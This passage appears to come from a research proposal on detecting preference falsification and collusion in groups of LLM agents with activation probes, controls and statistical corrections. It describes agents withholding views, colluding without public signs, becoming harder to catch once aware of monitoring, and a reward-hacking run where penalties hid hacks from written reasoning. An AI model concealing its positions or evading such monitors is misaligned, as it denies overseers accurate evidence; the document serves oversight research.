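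To train a similar probe for a discussion, the researcher needs examples in which a peer's statement, the peer's private view and the agent's own view can all differ. She could show the agent a private message in which a peer who publicly said "ship" admits to preferring "wait". She would label this example "wait", whatever the agent prefers.

Such a probe might learn a reference to an answer instead of the answer itself. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two people fill containers with different drinks. When asked what one of them believes, the model first represents, at layers 34 to 52, whether the answer is the first or the second drink in the story. The drink itself reaches the last token only after layer 56. A probe on an agent's middle layers could likewise learn "what the second speaker thinks"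 instead of "wait", so the training examples should vary the order in which the views appear.

The probe could also respond to outdated information of any kind. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that largely the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B respond to an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and a Python variable that keeps an old value. Directions derived from the photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than directions derived from the beliefs did. The researcher should test her probe on a discussion that contains an out-of-date log file but no disagreement. If the probe reacts, it is not specific to what the peers think.

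The wording of prompts also makes measurement difficult. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' representations of other people's beliefs shift with prompt changes that should not matter, while their representations of the facts are fairly stable.

These experiments involve only one or two characters, whereas an agent here has to judge how many of eleven peers agree with it. The agent's own estimate should therefore be the main measure, with the probe as a supplement. The probe is still useful because Sobotka and colleagues found that probes were usually more accurate than models' own reports about other players. The researcher can also check whether an agent knows which of its peers are reluctant, even if it misjudges how many there are. *TriEx* (2026) makes a similar check in games by comparing how agents rank their opponents on traits such as aggressiveness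 with the true ranking of opponents whose strategies are fixed.

### Controls

A probe meant to detect how an agent responds to pressure can end up detecting the pressure itself. Mohsin and Rahman found this fault in collusion monitors. Earlier tests gave the colluding agents an instruction to collude and gave the comparison agents none, so a monitor could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. A probe built with the method published in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another type of detector flagged 88 per cent of the colluders and 85 per cent of the refusers.

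Including refusers in the training data only appeared to solve the problem. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.00, but it mostly detected the note telling these agents they had declined, and its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt. In a better test, they gave every agent the same prompt and let each choose whether to join in. A probe trained on those choices had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instructions removed, so the activations contained some information about the decision.

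The proposed study has the advantage that its agents also choose freely. Some will give in and others will stand firm after reading the same arguments, and a detector of falsification should flag only the ones that give in. The researcher would add five control conditions.

| Control | What the agent reads | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing peers | arguments for its own answer | how often the probe raises a false alarm, since the agent has nothing to hide |
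| Mere mention | the same, but one peer briefly considered the rival answer | whether naming the rival answer changes the reading |
| Instructed answer | an order to state the rival answer | how often the probe finds an answer that the agent withholds |
| No speaker | the same arguments for the rival answer, without any speakers | how much agents change without a group |
| Secret ballot | the usual discussion, and a notice that nobody will see its answer | how much depends on being seen |

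Ni and Zou used the first three controls. The instructed answers are an imperfect test because agents told what to say may answer without considering the question. A probe may therefore miss more of these cases than cases where agents give in to their peers. The condition without a speaker matters because repeated text can change a model's answer even when it isn't attributed to anyone.

### Four hypotheses and what would refute them

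The theory of preference falsification in people leads to four predictions for agents.

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility widens the gap between private and stated positions | public statements and secret ballots after the same discussion | agents that privately favour "wait" say "ship" no more often in public |
| Agents overestimate agreement with the visible majority | their estimates and their peers' private answers | they estimate no more private support for the majority than there is |
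| Revealing the true distribution frees dissent | groups told the private count and groups told an unrelated figure | agents that privately favour "wait" say so no more often after hearing the count |
| Persuaded agents show no gap | agents given new evidence and agents under pressure alone | private answers or probe readings contradict the statements as often after new evidence as under pressure |

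A small study could miss a real difference, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say three percentage points. She should reject the hypothesis about visibility only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies below that threshold.

Testing the second hypothesis requires prompts that, unlike YS's, don't tell the agents what the others think. It also requires the agents' estimates from before the discussion. If they already expect most of their peers to say "ship" at that point, the discussion did not create the misperception.

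The third hypothesis is harder to test, because learning that ten of the twelve agents privately favour waiting is also evidence that waiting is right. The researcher can reduce this problem by counting only agents whose private answer was already "wait" just before the announcement, since they did not need persuading. The program should announce the ten-of-twelve figure, because agents might doubt it if it came from a peer.

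The last hypothesis is circular if "persuaded" means the private answer has changed, because such agents' private answers match their public statements by definition. The researcher has to persuade some agents by other means, such as a log showing that the failed payment test was a false alarm. These agents should then say "ship" in public and in private, and the probe should also read "ship". If it still reads "wait" as often as it does in agents under pressure, it is detecting their earlier reasoning, and its readings under pressure are not evidence of falsification.

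### From flagged turns to a rate

Suppose the study produces 1,000 turns and agents falsify their positions in 5 per cent of them, or 50. The probe flags 80 per cent of falsified turns (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of the others (its false-alarm rate). On average, it flags 40 of the 50 falsified turns and 47.5 of the other 950, for a total of 87.5. Fewer than half of the flags are correct, and the share of turns flagged, 8.75 per cent, is well above the true rate of 5 per cent.

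The researcher can correct the rate without knowing which flags are wrong. If q is the flagged share, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the estimated rate of falsification is

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5 per cent.

This is Warner's formula for randomised response, with s in place of p and f in place of 1 − p. Warner's pollster knows both probabilities because she designed the pointer, but a researcher with a probe has to estimate them from controls. Small errors in these estimates matter a lot when falsification is rare. If the researcher assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and the true rate is 7 per cent, the probe will flag about 107 turns and she will estimate a falsification rate of 7.5 per cent. If she assumes 5 per cent and the true rate is 3 per cent, she will estimate 2.5 per cent.

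Sensitivity is harder to establish, because nobody can label the falsified turns with certainty. If sensitivity could be anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent, a flagged share of 8.75 per cent is compatible with a falsification rate between 4.4 and 8.3 per cent, and the researcher should report that range.

Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. If the probe's false-alarm rate is the same for public statements and secret ballots, it cancels out when she subtracts one flagged share from the other. A difference of 3 points between the flagged shares means a difference of 3 / 0.75 = 4 points in falsification, and a modest error in the false-alarm rate hardly changes that estimate. She still has to check that being observed doesn't raise the number of false alarms.

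The same kind of correction works for the models that label agents' answers. In *Believed but Not Said*, one model labelled every private answer, and a second, independent model relabelled 200 of them. The two models agreed on 87.5 per cent after weighting. Applying the second model's pattern of corrections to all the answers lowered the estimated share of agents that ended with the false answer from 60.5 to 57.8 per cent.

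Like a list experiment, the probe estimates rates better than it identifies individuals. Its flags are still informative, since 46 per cent of flagged turns in the example are falsified, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. One flag doesn't justify overruling an agent, but a developer could return to the saved discussion and question that agent further.

### Why ten copies count as about two

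The calculation so far treats the 1,000 turns as independent, which gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 7.3 per cent. But ten copies of one model read nearly the same discussion, and the same probe is used on all ten, so an unusual phrase that causes a false alarm in one copy will probably cause one in others.

When n readings have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent readings:

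n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten copies count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred copies would count as 1.98, and adding more would never bring the count above two.

If the 1,000 turns come from 100 discussions with ten free agents each, and flags within a discussion have a correlation of 0.5, the turns contain as much information as about 182 independent ones. The standard error rises to 2.8 points, and the interval runs from zero to about 10.5 per cent. The researcher could no longer tell whether any falsification occurred. Running more discussions would help, but adding agents to each would not.

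She also shouldn't assume that every question is equally likely to produce falsification. Mansuri and colleagues gave each task its own withholding rate, and estimated the average rate and how much the rate varies between tasks. This keeps a few contentious releases on which nearly every agent gives in from making the overall estimate look more precise than it is.

### Pooling readings across agents

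A developer may want to know whether one discussion ended in a false consensus, not how often this happens. Rose and colleagues developed methods for a similar question about collusion. They run a probe on each agent and combine the scores into one score for the group, without knowing which agents collude. Ten agents can form 1,013 subgroups of two or more, any of which could be the colluding one. A method can either look for the subgroup that best explains the scores or average over all of them.

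The best way to combine scores depends on how many agents are falsifying their preferences. Suppose a group has ten agents, and honest agents score 0.1. If one agent scores 0.9, the highest score stands out, but the average rises only to 0.18. If all ten score 0.3, the average triples, though no single agent looks very suspicious. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best on every task. In a developer's group, detecting a lone dissenter would probably also require a different measure from detecting ten mildly reluctant agents.

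Their best method for each of four models had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on a blackjack game in which agents passed signals that ordinary readers of the transcript missed. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one of those settings, agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Preference falsification also usually arises without instructions, so the partial transfer is the more relevant result here.

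Mohsin and Rahman found that in 57 per cent of attempts at collusion, no colluder publicly argued for the group's target before the vote. A monitor with access to every agent's public position caught 5 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At the same false-alarm rate, the activation probe trained on agents' free choices caught 45 per cent, far more than the monitor but still less than half.

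*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) uses a different method to follow beliefs through a group. Each agent sees a small piece of a country's flag, exchanges guesses with the others and tries to name the country. Pavlova and Tanaka can replay a game with the same pieces and the same order of conversations while changing what one agent sees. They pool the agents' guesses, not their activations, so the game doesn't yet distinguish falsification from persuasion. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up the right country as contrary reports accumulated, even when its piece could only have come from that country's flag. Pavlova and Tanaka consider this a sign of sycophancy, but an agent that sincerely trusted its peers would have made the same guesses.

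Adding private answers and probe readings to this game would be a good first trial of the four records, because the researcher knows exactly what evidence each agent has. Group size also seems to matter. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent in eight a more informative piece of the flag, average accuracy improved by 40 per cent in groups of 8 but only by about 17 per cent in groups of 128. Larger groups also settled on a wrong answer less often and split into camps more often. So even if announcing a private count makes agents more willing to dissent in a group of twelve, it might have much less effect in a group of a hundred.

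### Access to activations and mixed groups

Researchers can read the activations of any model whose weights they can download. Customers of closed models usually receive only text, so they can collect statements, private answers and estimates of the group's view, but not probe readings. The company that runs the model would have to take those readings or let an outside evaluator do so. Running a probe on an open model while it reads the closed model's transcript can't replace them, for the same reason that limited the *AgentDecept* probe.

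A mixed group needs a separate probe for each model, because models differ in how many activations they have and how they use them. Each probe also has its own error rates. Suppose the probes for two models both flag 10 per cent of turns. If the first probe has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the corrected rate for its model is 6.7 per cent. If the second has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, the corrected rate is 3.8 per cent. Models flagged equally often can therefore differ in how often they falsify, so the researcher should correct each model's rate before combining them.

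Mixed groups require this extra work, but they can provide more independent readings. Suppose a group has five copies each of two models, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between copies of the same model and 0.1 between copies of different models. The ten readings are then equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones, compared with about 1.8 for ten copies of a single model.

### Keeping the readings out of training

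Training falsification away by penalising agents whenever the probe flags them could go wrong, as a training run at Google shows. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) to a small model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

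In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A penalty on probe readings would reward any change that lowers them. Agents might become more candid, or they might learn to represent withheld positions in a form that the probe can't read. The number of flags would fall in both cases, and researchers couldn't use the same probe to determine which change had occurred. Google's run concerned written reasoning, so it doesn't prove that activations would change in this way, but it shows how quickly a penalty can make a source of evidence unreliable. Choosing between versions of a model by their probe readings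 creates a milder form of the same problem.

Agents in the study shouldn't know about the probe. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up to their work in which agents learned that someone was monitoring them. The probe still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but it could catch far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. A probe may therefore work better if agents don't know about it, unlike the bogus pipeline, which worked because people believed a fake machine could measure their attitudes.

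Rewarding agents when their private and public answers match is no safer, because they could learn to repeat the group's answer in private. Developers who want more open dissent could instead reward agents for disclosing evidence against the majority's answer, and use the probe only afterwards to check whether falsification has fallen.
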